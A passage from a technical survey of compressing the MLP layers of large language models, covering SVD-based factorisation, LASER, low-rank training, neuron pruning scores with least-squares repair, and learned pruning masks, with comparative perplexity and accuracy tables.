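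Papers disagree on whether weights are low-rank. *AA-SVD* (2026) describes SVD methods as exploiting "the inherent low-rank structure of neural network weights", whereas *Adaptive Feature-based Low-Rank Compression of Large Language Models via Bayesian Optimization* (2024) says that the weights of pretrained language models mostly have a high rank. The figures above support the second view for MLP matrices.

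*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compares trained matrices with the Marchenko–Pastur law in more detail. For a random matrix with sides m ≤ n, the law confines the singular values to a band from 1 − √(m/n) to 1 + √(m/n), up to a constant factor. The band starts at zero for a square matrix. For an MLP matrix with n/m = 4, it runs from 0.5 to 1.5, so before training the weakest direction is a third as strong as the strongest. Training can then store information by weakening a direction relative to the rest.

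The spectra fit this account. In BERT and a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the MLP matrices had singular values both above and below the band. The corresponding directions tended to line up with the main directions in which the layer's inputs vary, while directions for singular values inside the band lined up much less. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern for W_gate and W_up, but its W_down had no singular values below the band.

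To test whether the small values matter, Staats and colleagues divided the singular values of each Pythia matrix by size into ten equal groups. They zeroed one group at a time in all matrices of one type and measured perplexity on a collection of books. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage, but in both MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth hurt more than removing groups from the middle of the spectrum. The size of a singular value is therefore a poor guide to whether the model can spare that MLP direction, and plain SVD, which discards the smallest values first, removes directions that matter more than some it keeps.

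### Weighting the error by real inputs

A small singular value can matter because the output depends on the inputs as well as the weights. If W′ is the compressed matrix, the error on input x is (W − W′)x. Plain SVD minimises the difference between W and W′, which minimises the output error only if the inputs are equally strong in all directions. For example, W might have 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, with inputs that are typically about 0.1 in the first coordinate and 10 in the second. Rank-1 SVD keeps the 3 and drops the 1, which causes an output error of about 10, whereas dropping the 3 would cause an error of about 0.3.

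ASVD (2023) deals with this by scaling. According to *SVD-LLM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), it multiplies each column of W by the average absolute size of the matching input coordinate, truncates the SVD of the scaled matrix, and divides the scale back out. In the example, the scaled singular values are 0.3 and 10, so ASVD correctly keeps the direction with the larger value.

Scaling does not account for correlations between input coordinates. Suppose two coordinates are always equal and W has the rows (2, −2) and (1, 1). The first row's output is always zero, but its singular value, 2.83, is twice the second's. Both coordinates have the same average size, so scaling leaves this ratio unchanged, and a rank-one approximation keeps the first row and loses the entire output. Li, Tang and Zhang's scaling of the LLaMA matrices has the same limitation, so their figures may understate how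 compressible the MLP's outputs are.

SVD-LLM removes the correlations as well. It computes a matrix S with SSᵀ = XXᵀ, where X holds the calibration inputs, so that the rows of S⁻¹X are perpendicular and have length one. This step is called whitening. The output error is then

(W − W′)X = (WS − W′S)(S⁻¹X)

Multiplying a matrix on the right by S⁻¹X leaves the sum of its squared entries unchanged, so the squared output error equals the sum of squared entries of WS − W′S. For a given rank, the best choice of W′S is the truncated SVD of WS, and multiplying it on the right by S⁻¹ gives W′. The squared error on the calibration text is then the sum of the discarded squared singular values of WS.

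The formula fails when S has no inverse, which happens if two inputs are always equal. *SVD-LLM V2* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2025) found that this causes problems in practice. The original procedure failed with an error on one matrix from Llama 3 8B. On another, at 60% compression, its loss was 5.98, while the theoretical minimum was 3.52. The paper's revised procedure computes S with a second SVD and reached the minimum on both matrices.

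*Cross-Layer Subspace Coupling for LLM Compression* (2026) provides evidence that compression should minimise output error rather than weight error. On Pythia-1.4B, one method reproduced the weights 37.2% more accurately than SVD-LLM, but its output error was three times as high and its perplexity 3.2 times as high.

Even a perfect truncation is only perfect for one matrix. Tang and colleagues prove that no rank-r replacement can beat the whitened one on a fixed set of inputs, and add that this implies nothing about the whole nonlinear network. In a gated MLP, an error in W_up matters only where the gate is open, and every error changes the inputs of all later layers. Most methods since SVD-LLM try to repair this gap:

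- *AA-SVD* accounts for the shift in a layer's inputs that results from compressing the layers before it.
- *Dobi-SVD* (2025) truncates activations directly and uses gradients to learn how many directions each layer should keep.
- *Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)* (2026) and *LACE-SVD* (2026) also weight errors by their effect on the model's loss.
- Lavrinovics, Letizia and colleagues (2026), in *SigmaScale*, learn the row and column scales instead of calculating them. The scaling lowered an entropy-based effective rank, and the larger this reduction was, the smaller the compression loss.
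- *Per-Matrix Optimality Is Not Enough* (2026) starts from whitened matrices, then tunes each block as a whole and finally the entire model.

### What SVD compression achieves

Wang, Zheng and colleagues compressed every matrix in LLaMA-7B by the same proportion and reported its average accuracy on seven tests of common-sense and mathematical reasoning.

| Weights removed | Plain SVD, perplexity on WikiText-2 | ASVD, same | SVD-LLM, same | SVD-LLM, perplexity on C4 | SVD-LLM, accuracy |
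|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.68 | 5.68 | 5.68 | 7.34 | 52% |
| 20% | 20,061 | 11.14 | 7.94 | 15.84 | 44% |
| 40% | 52,489 | 1,407 | 13.11 | 49.83 | 37% |
| 60% | 105,474 | 57,057 | 42.30 | 246.89 | 31% |

Plain SVD destroys the model even at the mildest setting. Weighting by inputs greatly reduces the damage, but what remains is still large. After losing 60% of its weights, the SVD-LLM model scored 31%, the same as the plain SVD model with a perplexity of 20,061, so it was probably close to guessing. The calibration text also came from WikiText-2. Removing 20% of the weights raised perplexity by 40% on WikiText-2 but more than doubled it on C4, a collection of web text, so the compressed matrices are fitted to the calibration text.

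These results cover attention and MLP matrices together, so they do not isolate the effect of compressing the MLP. MLP matrices hold two thirds of the weights in a LLaMA-7B block, and a uniform 20% cut reduces each one's rank from 4096 to 2388. Because their spectra are flat, they probably cause a disproportionate share of the damage. The obvious remedy would be to compress attention harder and spare the MLP. SVD-LLM V2 assigns each matrix its own compression ratio, but it balances the ratios within each matrix type, for instance among all the W_up matrices in the model, so it can shift cuts between layers but not from the MLP to attention.

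The gains that successors report do not always carry over to newer models. The second version of SVD-LLM, by Wang, Alam and colleagues, lowered LLaMA-7B's perplexity at 20% compression from 7.94 to 7.12. But when *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (2026) compared the methods on newer models, the two versions performed almost identically, with perplexities of 10.96 for both on Mistral-7B and 17.11 and 17.15 on Qwen3-8B. *Dobi-SVD* reports a perplexity of 9.07 for LLaMA-7B at 40% compression, well below the 13.11 in the table above. In the 2026 comparison, however, it did worse than SVD-LLM on Mistral-7B (12.37) and Qwen3-8B (18.54) and better on Llama 3 8B (31.54 against 34.64). The choice of model seems to matter as much as the choice of method.

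Optimising several matrices together helps more clearly. *Per-Matrix Optimality Is Not Enough* starts from a perplexity of 42.1 for LLaMA-7B at 60% compression, about the same as SVD-LLM's. Tuning whole blocks reduced it to 19.1 and tuning the whole model to 11.4, using 256 text sequences. Downstream accuracy remained well below the uncompressed model's. The last stage is also a short retraining, so the recovery, like that of the fine-tuned WikiSQL models, is weak evidence that the original model was redundant.

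Low-rank factorisation can also make use of the uneven activity of MLP neurons. *SoLA* (Huang, Huang and Wen, 2025) keeps the minority of MLP components that contribute most and factorises the rest. On LLaMA-2-70B, with 30% of the weights removed, perplexity was 4.44, against 6.95 for the best previous method. If only the strongest neurons need their full weights, a single rank for the whole matrix describes its redundancy poorly.

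### When truncating an MLP matrix improves answers

*The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) presents evidence for low-rank structure. Its method, LASER, uses SVD to replace one weight matrix in one layer with a low-rank approximation, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. For each task, Sharma et al. chose the matrix, layer and rank that performed best on a validation set, then reported accuracy on separate test questions.

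On CounterFact, a set of factual questions such as a person's mother tongue, the accuracy of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J rose from 13.1% to 24.0%, with no training at all. The large gains came from MLP matrices in the later layers, above all the input matrix. Truncating MLP matrices in early layers did harm, and truncating attention matrices did little harm but brought little benefit. Other tasks and models gained less consistently:

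| Task | GPT-J before | GPT-J after | Llama 2 7B before | Llama 2 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 13.1% | 24.0% | 35.6% | 37.6% |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 50.2% | 56.2% | 59.3% | 64.5% |
| HotPotQA (multi-step questions) | 19.6% | 19.5% | 16.5% | 17.2% |
| Epistemic reasoning | 37.1% | 38.3% | 44.8% | 63.4% |

Sharma and colleagues also found that the facts the truncated model recovered were mostly rare in GPT-J's training data. Before truncation, the model had often answered these questions with a common word such as "the" or "of". When they kept only the small singular values, the model produced either common words or wrong answers of the right kind. They suggest that the parts of the matrix with large and small singular values push towards conflicting answers, and that the model then outputs the generic word.

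*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) offers the related explanation that MLP layers store which words generally follow which. For example, "in" makes "the" likely whatever the context, and weakening that association makes the model more likely to give the answer specific to the question. On this view, the truncated directions served a function, but it was unhelpful for these questions.

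LASER seems to contradict the finding that small singular values matter. Staats and colleagues propose that fine-tuning explains the difference. They fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning hardly changed the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. They conclude that small singular values matter mainly in fine-tuned models, and warn that compressing a model after safety training could undo some of that training.

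This explains only part of the difference, because their own Pythia model had no fine-tuning and still got worse. A simpler explanation is that the two experiments measured different things. Sharma and colleagues truncated one late matrix, chosen to suit a task, and counted correct answers. Staats and colleagues truncated all matrices of a type at once and measured how well the model predicted general text. The results agree where the measurements overlap, since truncating GPT-J's MLP input matrix raised its perplexity on its training data from 4.8 to 5.0. LASER shows that removing certain directions from a few late MLP matrices improves answers to some questions, but not that the model as a whole could do without those directions.

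### Training with low-rank activations

All these methods compress a finished model. *CoLA* builds the low rank in before training. It starts from the observation that the MLP activations of GPT-2 have an effective rank well below their full dimension, and replaces each weight matrix W with two thin matrices and a nonlinearity σ between them:

Wx becomes B σ(Ax)

*CoLA* factorises weight matrices into thin layers with a nonlinearity between them. In models with 60 million to 7 billion parameters, this roughly halved the computation while keeping quality about the same. Both *CoLA* and *LaX* (2025) found that factorising without the nonlinearity often noticeably reduces quality. *LaX* trained plain low-rank models and CoLA models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and improved both kinds at every size by adding connections between the thin layers.

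*CoLA* is weak evidence that ordinary MLP matrices are redundant, because it in effect replaces each matrix W with a small bottleneck MLP, B σ(Ax). The nonlinearity lets this MLP compute functions that no matrix can, so it is not a low-rank approximation of Wx, and no SVD of a trained model would produce it. The result is also consistent with the flat spectra in the LoRAP measurements, which describe weights produced by ordinary training, whereas *CoLA* concerns a different network that performs the same task.

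The amount of training may matter too. *LaX* used token-to-parameter ratios that were roughly optimal for a fixed computing budget, far below that of Llama 3.2 1B. A low-rank model that matches a full-rank one on a short training run could fall behind on a longer one if the full-rank model keeps using its extra directions.

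## Removing neurons from a trained model without retraining

Factorising the weight matrices of trained MLP layers saves little, so methods that shrink these layers without retraining usually delete whole hidden neurons. *TriSP* (2026), which presents one such method, classifies earlier methods by how they rank the parts of a model and whether they repair what remains after pruning. Early work concentrated on ranking, but later results suggest that repair matters at least as much.

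### Grouping and deleting

One-shot width pruning first groups the weights that must be removed together. For a gated neuron, these come from all three MLP matrices. *LLM-Pruner* (2023), an early method for pruning whole structures from large language models, finds these groups automatically. It starts from one neuron, marks every neuron that depends on it, and then does the same for each newly marked neuron.

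The method then runs calibration text, often 128 or 256 sequences, through the model and scores each group. It deletes the lowest-scoring groups and adjusts W_down to compensate for their removal.

### Scoring the neurons

The simplest way to choose which neurons to remove is to score them by the size of their weights. This needs no calibration text, but it ignores how strongly each neuron activates, and Santacroce and colleagues found that it did worse than removing neurons at random.

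*SARATHI* (Behera, Singh and colleagues, 2026) also uses only the weights, but looks for neurons that depart from a shared pattern. It approximates the absolute values in a weight matrix by a rank-16 product of two non-negative matrices. A neuron's score is the sum of its weights that the approximation misses by more than a threshold, averaged over its three matrices if the layer is gated. In Llama-3-8B and OPT-6.7B, the approximation leaves an error of 60.1% to 61.4% of the matrix's norm. If the weights were random draws from a normal distribution, replacing every absolute value with the average would leave almost the same error, √(1 − 2/π) or 60.3%. The approximation therefore probably captures little beyond the typical size of a weight, and the score may be similar to plain weight magnitude.

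Activation scores measure the damage to the layer's output. Let h_j be the activation of neuron j and b_j its column of W_down. Deleting the neuron removes h_j b_j from the output, so the average squared error is

E[h_j²] × ‖b_j‖²

where E means the average over the calibration tokens and ‖b_j‖ is the length of b_j. Ranking neurons by this error gives the same order as Wanda-sp, the whole-neuron version of an unstructured pruning method called Wanda. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), in which an AI agent prunes and edits a small language model, uses the same score. Coello de Portugal Mecke, Hanika and Schmidt-Thieme (2026), in *Prune, Update and Trim*, and Kwek and Yin (2025), in *COMPACT*, use E[h_j²] alone, which ignores the outgoing weights. Kwek and Yin also delete rare tokens from the vocabulary and leave them out of the average, because the pruned model will never see them.

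The formula is exact for one neuron, but the errors from deleting several neurons do not just add up. Tang and colleagues give the missing term, which is 2 E[h_i h_j] (b_i · b_j) for each pair of deleted neurons i and j. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and deleting either one alone would cause an error of 1. Deleting both causes no error if their outgoing weights are opposite, because their contributions cancel, and an error of 4 if their outgoing weights are equal. The individual scores add up to 2 in both cases.

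Tang and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the coordinates before deleting any, so that the extra terms vanish. But the new coordinates are mixtures of neurons, so the layer still has to compute every original neuron to form them.

An, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, use the variance of h_j instead of E[h_j²]. Variance suits their method, FLAP, because it also adds a constant vector to the layer's output to replace the average contribution of the deleted neurons. Consider a neuron that always outputs about 5 and another that varies between −1 and 1 around an average of zero. If their outgoing weights have equal length, Wanda-sp deletes the varying neuron first, whereas pruning by variance first deletes the steady one, and the constant replaces nearly all of its contribution.

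A neuron can also change the layer's output a good deal without affecting the model's predictions. Taylor scores estimate the effect on the loss L from its slope. In *Scalpel and Brush*, the formula for setting neuron j to zero is

change in L ≈ −Σₜ h_{t,j} ∂L/∂h_{t,j}

where t runs over the tokens. This takes the later layers into account, but requires running the whole model backwards to obtain the gradients. According to *TriSP*, some methods cut this cost by taking gradients only for LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to frozen weights. This let one of them prune LLaMA-65B on a single GPU.

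The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly. If L = (h − 1)² and h = 1, the slope is zero, so the estimated increase in loss from deletion is zero, but setting h to 0 raises the loss by 1. Second-order methods add ½h² times the curvature of the loss, which is 2 in this example, and so correctly estimate an increase of 1. The full matrix of curvatures for billions of weights is too large to compute, so second-order pruning of language models usually works with the squared error of one layer's output, which also determines how best to adjust the remaining weights to compensate.

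### The least-squares repair

Let h be the layer's hidden vector and W its output matrix, W_down. If S is the set of kept neurons and R the set of removed ones, the output is

W h = W_S h_S + W_R h_R

Deletion discards the second term. The repair estimates the removed activations from the kept ones as A h_S, choosing the matrix A to minimise the average of ‖h_R − A h_S‖². Let C = E[h hᵀ] be the table of average products for all pairs of neurons, and let C_RS be the block that pairs removed neurons with kept ones. Setting the derivative with respect to A to zero gives A C_SS = C_RS, so A = C_RS C_SS⁻¹. Replacing h_R by A h_S turns the output matrix into

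W_S + W_R C_RS C_SS⁻¹

This matrix also minimises the squared error of the layer's output. It has the same shape as W_S, so the repair adds no weights. One pass over the calibration text is enough to compute C, which has about 67 million entries for each layer of Llama-3.2-1B.

The part of h_R that the kept neurons cannot predict has the second-moment matrix

U = C_RR − C_RS C_SS⁻¹ C_SR

If only neuron j is removed, U is a single number and the remaining error is U × ‖b_j‖². Removing a neuron with nonzero output weights therefore leaves no error only if its activation is exactly a weighted sum of the kept neurons' activations.

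If two neurons have E[h₁²] = E[h₂²] = 1 and E[h₁h₂] = ρ, then removing the second gives A = ρ, so the repair adds ρ times the second neuron's outgoing weights to those of the first. The unexplained share of the removed signal is U = 1 − ρ², which is 19% at a correlation of 0.9 and 75% at 0.5.

Several kept neurons can together replace a removed one even if each is only weakly correlated with it. If four kept neurons are uncorrelated with each other and each has a correlation of 0.5 with the removed neuron, then U = 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0, and the repair is perfect. But the repair can use only linear relationships. If the removed neuron is h₂ = h₁² and h₁ is symmetric around zero, h₁ determines h₂ completely, but their correlation is zero, so the repair recovers nothing from h₁.

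Second-order scores follow from the same error. Ling, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SlimGPT*, adapt a classic method called Optimal Brain Surgeon and score neuron j by

‖b_j‖² / (C⁻¹)_jj

The number 1/(C⁻¹)_jj measures the part of neuron j's activation that the other neurons can't predict, so the score is the error left after the best repair. In the two-neuron example, the score is 1 − ρ² when the outgoing weights have length one. Every deletion changes the scores, and recomputing them each time would be slow, so Ling and colleagues delete neurons in batches that shrink from 1,024 to 8. Fixed batches of 128 were only slightly worse, giving a half-pruned LLaMA-7B a perplexity of 39.73 instead of 38.83.

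### When the best fit does harm

The least-squares repair is the best one for the calibration text, but not necessarily for other text. If there are fewer tokens than kept neurons, C_SS has no inverse, and even with more tokens the inverse can magnify chance patterns. *FastForward Pruning* (2025) uses ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients and leads to

W_S + W_R C_RS (C_SS + λI)⁻¹

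A larger λ keeps the repaired matrix closer to the original W_S. Haruta, Matsumoto and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula in *RCPU* by penalising changes to the original weights.

Haruta and colleagues found that repair by ridge regression could damage a model even with the best λ. They removed 30% of both the MLP neurons and the attention from LLaMA-7B, using 128 calibration sequences. Average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests was 51.7% with ridge regression, compared with 54.0% for Wanda-sp with no repair and 66.0% for the unpruned model. With 512 sequences, ridge regression lowered perplexity more than their own method did, but lower perplexity did not always bring higher accuracy. They used WikiText-2 both for calibration and for measuring perplexity, so perplexity probably favours a close fit to the calibration text.

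Their method allows only a rotation of the layer's output, which changes its direction but preserves lengths and angles. The rotation has about a third as many degrees of freedom as the ridge repair. With 128 sequences, the rotation plus one overall scaling factor gave 56.3% accuracy at the same pruning rate. Its advantage over ridge regression shrank with more data. On Llama-2-13B with 512 sequences, accuracy was 59.8% with the rotation, 59.0% with ridge regression and 44.0% for unrepaired Wanda-sp.

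Yu, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *COEC*, rotate the kept weights on both the input and output sides and also rescale their singular values. Their experiments separate the effects of score and repair better than most. They removed 30% of the columns in both attention and MLP layers, using three published scores, and then applied either the repair that normally goes with the score or their own. The perplexities on WikiText-2 were:

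| Score | Repair | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda-sp | none | 14.35 | 6.20 | 15.15 | 13.90 |
| Wanda-sp | two-sided | 10.89 | 5.61 | 13.26 | 9.64 |
| Variance (FLAP) | constant | 11.89 | 5.86 | 8.82 | 6.85 |
| Variance (FLAP) | two-sided | 10.86 | 5.58 | 7.98 | 6.71 |
| Wanda-sp × variance | rotation | 11.57 | 5.69 | 7.98 | 7.03 |
| Wanda-sp × variance | two-sided | 10.91 | 5.58 | 7.63 | 6.74 |

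With the same repair, the choice of score hardly matters on the Llama models, but on Qwen2.5-14B and 32B both scores that include the variance do much better. Simple repairs can be good enough for light pruning. When Yu and colleagues removed only 10% or 20% and used the FLAP score, the constant gave a lower perplexity than their own repair on five of six models.

Pruning neurons without adding a constant to replace their average output can greatly raise a model's perplexity. Behera and colleagues pruned 40% of the hidden neurons in OPT-2.7B and measured a perplexity of 2,082 without this correction and 18.98 with it. They attribute the difference to the OPT family normalising after each layer, but among the OPT models Voita and colleagues studied, only the 350M one does so. ReLU is a likelier cause. Its outputs are never negative, so every neuron that ever activates has a positive average,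 and deleting thousands of them shifts the layer's output.

### How much one-shot pruning can remove

Early studies mostly used LLaMA-7B. The table below gives perplexity on WikiText-2 and average accuracy on seven common-sense tests, on which random guessing scores about 36%. The shares refer to the whole model's parameters. LLM-Pruner's figures were measured after pruning and LoRA fine-tuning, while the other two methods used no retraining.

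| Share removed | LLM-Pruner, fine-tuned | SlimGPT | Olica |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.63 / 66.1% | 12.63 / 66.1% | 12.63 / 66.1% |
| 20% | 18.01 / 61.5% | 16.99 / 63.8% | – |
| 25% | 20.57 / 58.7% | 19.11 / 62.5% | 16.69 / 63.5% |
| 33% | 24.50 / 55.4% | 24.55 / 60.4% | 19.83 / 61.2% |
| 50% | 40.64 / 48.4% | 38.83 / 52.2% | – |

The unpruned perplexity is more than twice the 5.68 in the SVD experiments because Ling and colleagues cut the text into pieces of 128 tokens, which gives the model less context. An and colleagues started from an almost identical 12.62, and their method, FLAP, reached 14.62 after removing 20% and 31.80 after removing 50%. For LLM-Pruner at 50% without fine-tuning, they report 112 in a table and 131 in the text, both much higher than FLAP's perplexity.

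He and Lin (2025), in *Olica*, instead repair the pruned MLP with a small low-rank matrix that predicts its lost output from the layer's input. They apply the matrix only to layers whose error is close to linear in that input. This adds a few parameters, but their method took only 7 minutes, 256 text samples and 3 GB of GPU memory, compared with 3 hours, 50,000 samples and 30 GB for LLM-Pruner with its fine-tuning.

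Studies of newer models still find clear losses. Behera and colleagues pruned only MLP neurons, so their reported percentages refer to the hidden width. Removing 30% of the MLP neurons in Llama-3-8B removes about a fifth of the model's weights.

| Model | Unpruned | 15% | 20% | 30% | 40% | Accuracy, unpruned | Accuracy at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.14 | 7.28 | 7.70 | 8.70 | 9.92 | – | 54.4% |
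| Mistral-7B | 5.32 | 6.45 | 6.71 | 7.41 | 8.38 | – | 53.3% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 4.88 | – | 5.42 | 5.85 | 6.40 | 69.2% | 62.6% |
| OPT-2.7B | 12.47 | 12.52 | 13.25 | 15.61 | 18.98 | 54.4% | 52.7% |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 11.29 | 11.95 | 13.99 | 16.52 | 58.0% | 56.2% |

At 30%, perplexity rose by between 20% and 42%. These figures may understate the increase for the Llama and Mistral models, because Behera and colleagues fitted the repair to WikiText-2, which they also used to measure perplexity. For OPT, they fitted it to C4.

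Low perplexity did not guarantee high accuracy. Choosing which neurons to remove by activation instead of by weights raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity at 30% pruning from 8.70 to 9.04, but also raised its accuracy from 54.4% to 58.5%. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern. LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy on five tests was 59.1% with the activation score and 54.3% with the weight score. On LLaMA-2-13B, a competing method that uses calibration data for both scoring and repair had a higher perplexity (6.27) but also a higher accuracy (66.8%).

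How a method spreads the cuts over the layers matters as much as the choice of neurons. Behera and colleagues pruned Llama-3-8B by 30% and measured a perplexity of 15.76 with equal widths in all layers, compared with 8.70 when one threshold for the whole model set each layer's width. Ling and colleagues removed half of LLaMA-7B and got a perplexity of 123 with equal shares per layer. Pruning early layers lightly and late layers heavily reduced this to 38.8, and the opposite pattern raised it to 381. When they pruned only the first layer, the error in later MLP outputs grew with depth. Deleting live neurons therefore seems to do the most damage in early layers, even though those layers have the most dead neurons in OPT-66B.

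Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues deal with accumulated errors by pruning the MLP layers in sequence, so that each layer's calibration reflects the cuts before it. They use the unrestricted least-squares repair and also remove attention heads. They compare the method with 2SSP, which narrows the MLP layers without repairing them and drops whole attention layers. At 50% sparsity, the perplexities on WikiText-2 were:

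| Model | Unpruned | 2SSP | Sequential pruning with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20.97 | 371.8 | 108.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.75 | 166.2 | 65.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.75 | 63.84 | 40.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.73 | 41.94 | 28.44 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.64 | 23.53 | 18.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.59 | 19.39 | 15.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.41 | 34.75 | 39.25 |

The repair helped every Qwen3 model but not Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity rose less in larger models, doubling for Qwen3-32B and rising fivefold for Qwen3-0.6B. Kwek and Yin found that even at 10% pruning, almost all the earlier methods they tested brought small models close to random guessing on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They suggest that small models have little redundancy because developers train them on so much data per parameter.

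Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues also argue that their method makes 95% sparsity possible, but their perplexities do not support this. At that sparsity, Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 1,696, which means it was as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 1,696 tokens.

A smaller unpruned model from the same family is a harder baseline to beat than other pruning methods. Qwen3-8B pruned by half has about as many weights as Qwen3-4B, but its perplexity is 28.44, compared with 13.75 for the 4B model. Even Qwen3-14B pruned by half, at 18.19, is worse than the unpruned 4B model. In the older LLaMA family, Ling and colleagues cut the 30B model to 16.3 billion parameters and measured an accuracy of 65.5%, below the 68.2% of the unpruned 13B model. At these pruning rates, using a smaller model would have been better than one-shot pruning a larger one. Many later methods therefore learn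 during training which parts to remove, or retrain the pruned model.

### MLP layers against attention layers

When researchers remove whole layers, they usually remove attention first. In the translation models that Wang and Tu tested, the decoder's feed-forward layers were the most important and its self-attention layers the least. The order stayed the same with other random seeds, in deeper and wider models, and in models trained with randomly skipped layers. Self-attention may be easier to remove from a translation decoder than from a language model, because the translation decoder also has attention to the source sentence. But *What Matters in Transformers? Not All Attention is Needed* (2024) reports that removing whole attention layers from language models also does less harm than removing whole MLP layers.

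These comparisons count an MLP layer and an attention layer as equivalent, although their sizes are very different. Behera and colleagues calculate that in models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share keys and values, the MLP layers hold 4.2 to 4.7 times as many weights as the attention layers. Dropping one MLP layer therefore removes more weights than dropping four attention layers.

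2SSP narrows MLP layers and drops whole attention layers. The number of attention layers it drops is L × s^(r/1.5), where L is the number of blocks, s is the overall share of weights to remove, and r is the ratio of MLP to attention weights. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 blocks and r = 4.2, a 25% target removes one attention layer and a 50% target removes five. At 50%, attention loses 16% of its weights and the MLP layers have to lose about 58% of theirs. Under this rule, most of the removed weights come from the MLP layers until pruning becomes extreme.

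The two findings are compatible, since each MLP layer may contain many neurons that the rest of the layer can partly replace, even though the model needs every layer. Results for Llama-3.1-8B at 50% sparsity fit this explanation. BlockPruner, which removes whole attention and MLP layers, gave a perplexity of 163, while 2SSP, which narrows the MLP layers, gave 34.75.

Haruta and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, which would remove equal numbers of weights from attention and MLP layers and repair both equally well. They removed 30% of both parts of LLaMA-7B and then repaired them separately. Perplexity was 21.94 with no repair, 20.22 with only the MLP outputs repaired, 18.91 with only the attention outputs repaired and 18.35 with both. Repairing attention helped more, although attention has only half as many weights as the MLP in this model. Haruta and colleagues suggest this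 is because attention comes first in each block, so its errors also distort the MLP's input. Attention layers may thus be easy to drop whole, yet trimming attention in every block may do more harm per weight than trimming the MLP.

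## Pruning followed by retraining and distillation

One-shot pruning often leaves a model worse than a smaller unpruned model from the same family, so companies that release pruned models retrain them on about 100 billion to several trillion tokens. Learned masks select which neurons to prune using scores adjusted during training instead of fixed scores. Distillation trains the pruned model on the original model's outputs, which provide more information than the next word of a text alone. Retraining makes the results harder to interpret, though, because the model may relearn what pruning removed.

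### Masks learned during training

A mask multiplies each hidden neuron's contribution by a number called a gate:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ mᵢ hᵢ(x) bᵢ

Here hᵢ(x) is the neuron's activation, bᵢ its outgoing weights and mᵢ its gate. A gate of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, and a gate of 0 removes it. Training adjusts all the gates together to keep the loss low, so it can handle duplicate neurons, which make individual neuron scores misleading. If two neurons carry the same signal, closing one gate makes the other neuron more important, and the next gradient reflects this.

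The loss alone does not push gates closed, so the method also needs some pressure towards fewer neurons. *Auto-Sizing the Transformer Network* (Murray, Kinnison and colleagues, 2019) applied such pressure without gates while training small translation models from scratch. After each ordinary training step, a second step shortened every row of weights by a fixed amount and zeroed any row shorter than that. If the amount is 0.01, a row of length 1 shrinks to 0.99 and a row of length 0.008 becomes zero.

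A strong enough penalty removed every neuron from all 12 MLP layers, and with them almost a third of the model's 39.6 million parameters. Tigrinya-to-English translation, trained on only 15,000 sentence pairs, improved from 3.6 to 7.4 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. French-to-English translation, trained on 235,000 pairs, fell from 35.0 to 33.5. The Tigrinya model was over-parameterised in the textbook sense of having too many weights for its data, unlike today's large language models.

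Later methods do use gates, but the number of open gates changes in jumps, which gives gradient descent nothing to follow. The usual solution makes the gates random during training. As Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, each gate has a trainable number z. At every step, the method draws a random u between 0 and 1 and computes

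v = sigmoid(log(u / (1 − u)) + z)

m = 1.2v − 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1

The constants 1.2 and 0.1 are typical choices. With them, the gate is above zero with probability sigmoid(z + 2.4), which is 50% for z = −2.4 and 99% for z = 2.2. The average of these probabilities, k, is the expected share of neurons that survive. It changes smoothly with the z values, so training can steer it to a target share ρ through an extra term in the loss:

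λ₁(k − ρ) + λ₂(k − ρ)²

The multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ also change during training to push k towards ρ. After training, a threshold makes each gate binary.

*Structured Pruning Learns Compact and Accurate Models* (Xia, Zhong and Chen, 2022) applied gates of this kind to BERT, a language model with 12 blocks and a hidden width of 3,072. Its method, CoFi, puts gates on neurons, attention heads, whole layers and the model width, and trains them together with the weights on one task at a time. When CoFi removed 60% of the weights, the average hidden width fell by 71% to 884, and the average number of attention heads per layer fell from 12 to 7.3. The model width fell only from 768 to about 760. Accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, was 85.1%, compared with 84.8% for the unpruned model. Like the WikiSQL experiments, this shows how little of the MLP one narrow task needs,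 but it doesn't show how much could be removed from a general model.

Sheared LLaMA (2023), by an overlapping group, applied learned masks to general-purpose models. It learned the masks for Llama 2 7B while continuing pre-training on general text, then trained the pruned model further without distillation. According to Huang and colleagues, its training used about 50 billion tokens.

### Training only the gates

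Two methods from 2026 freeze the weights and train only the gates. This tests redundancy better because the surviving neurons cannot relearn anything. LLaMA-7B needs only about 353,000 gates, one for each neuron and attention head, and Huang and colleagues trained them on 30 million tokens.

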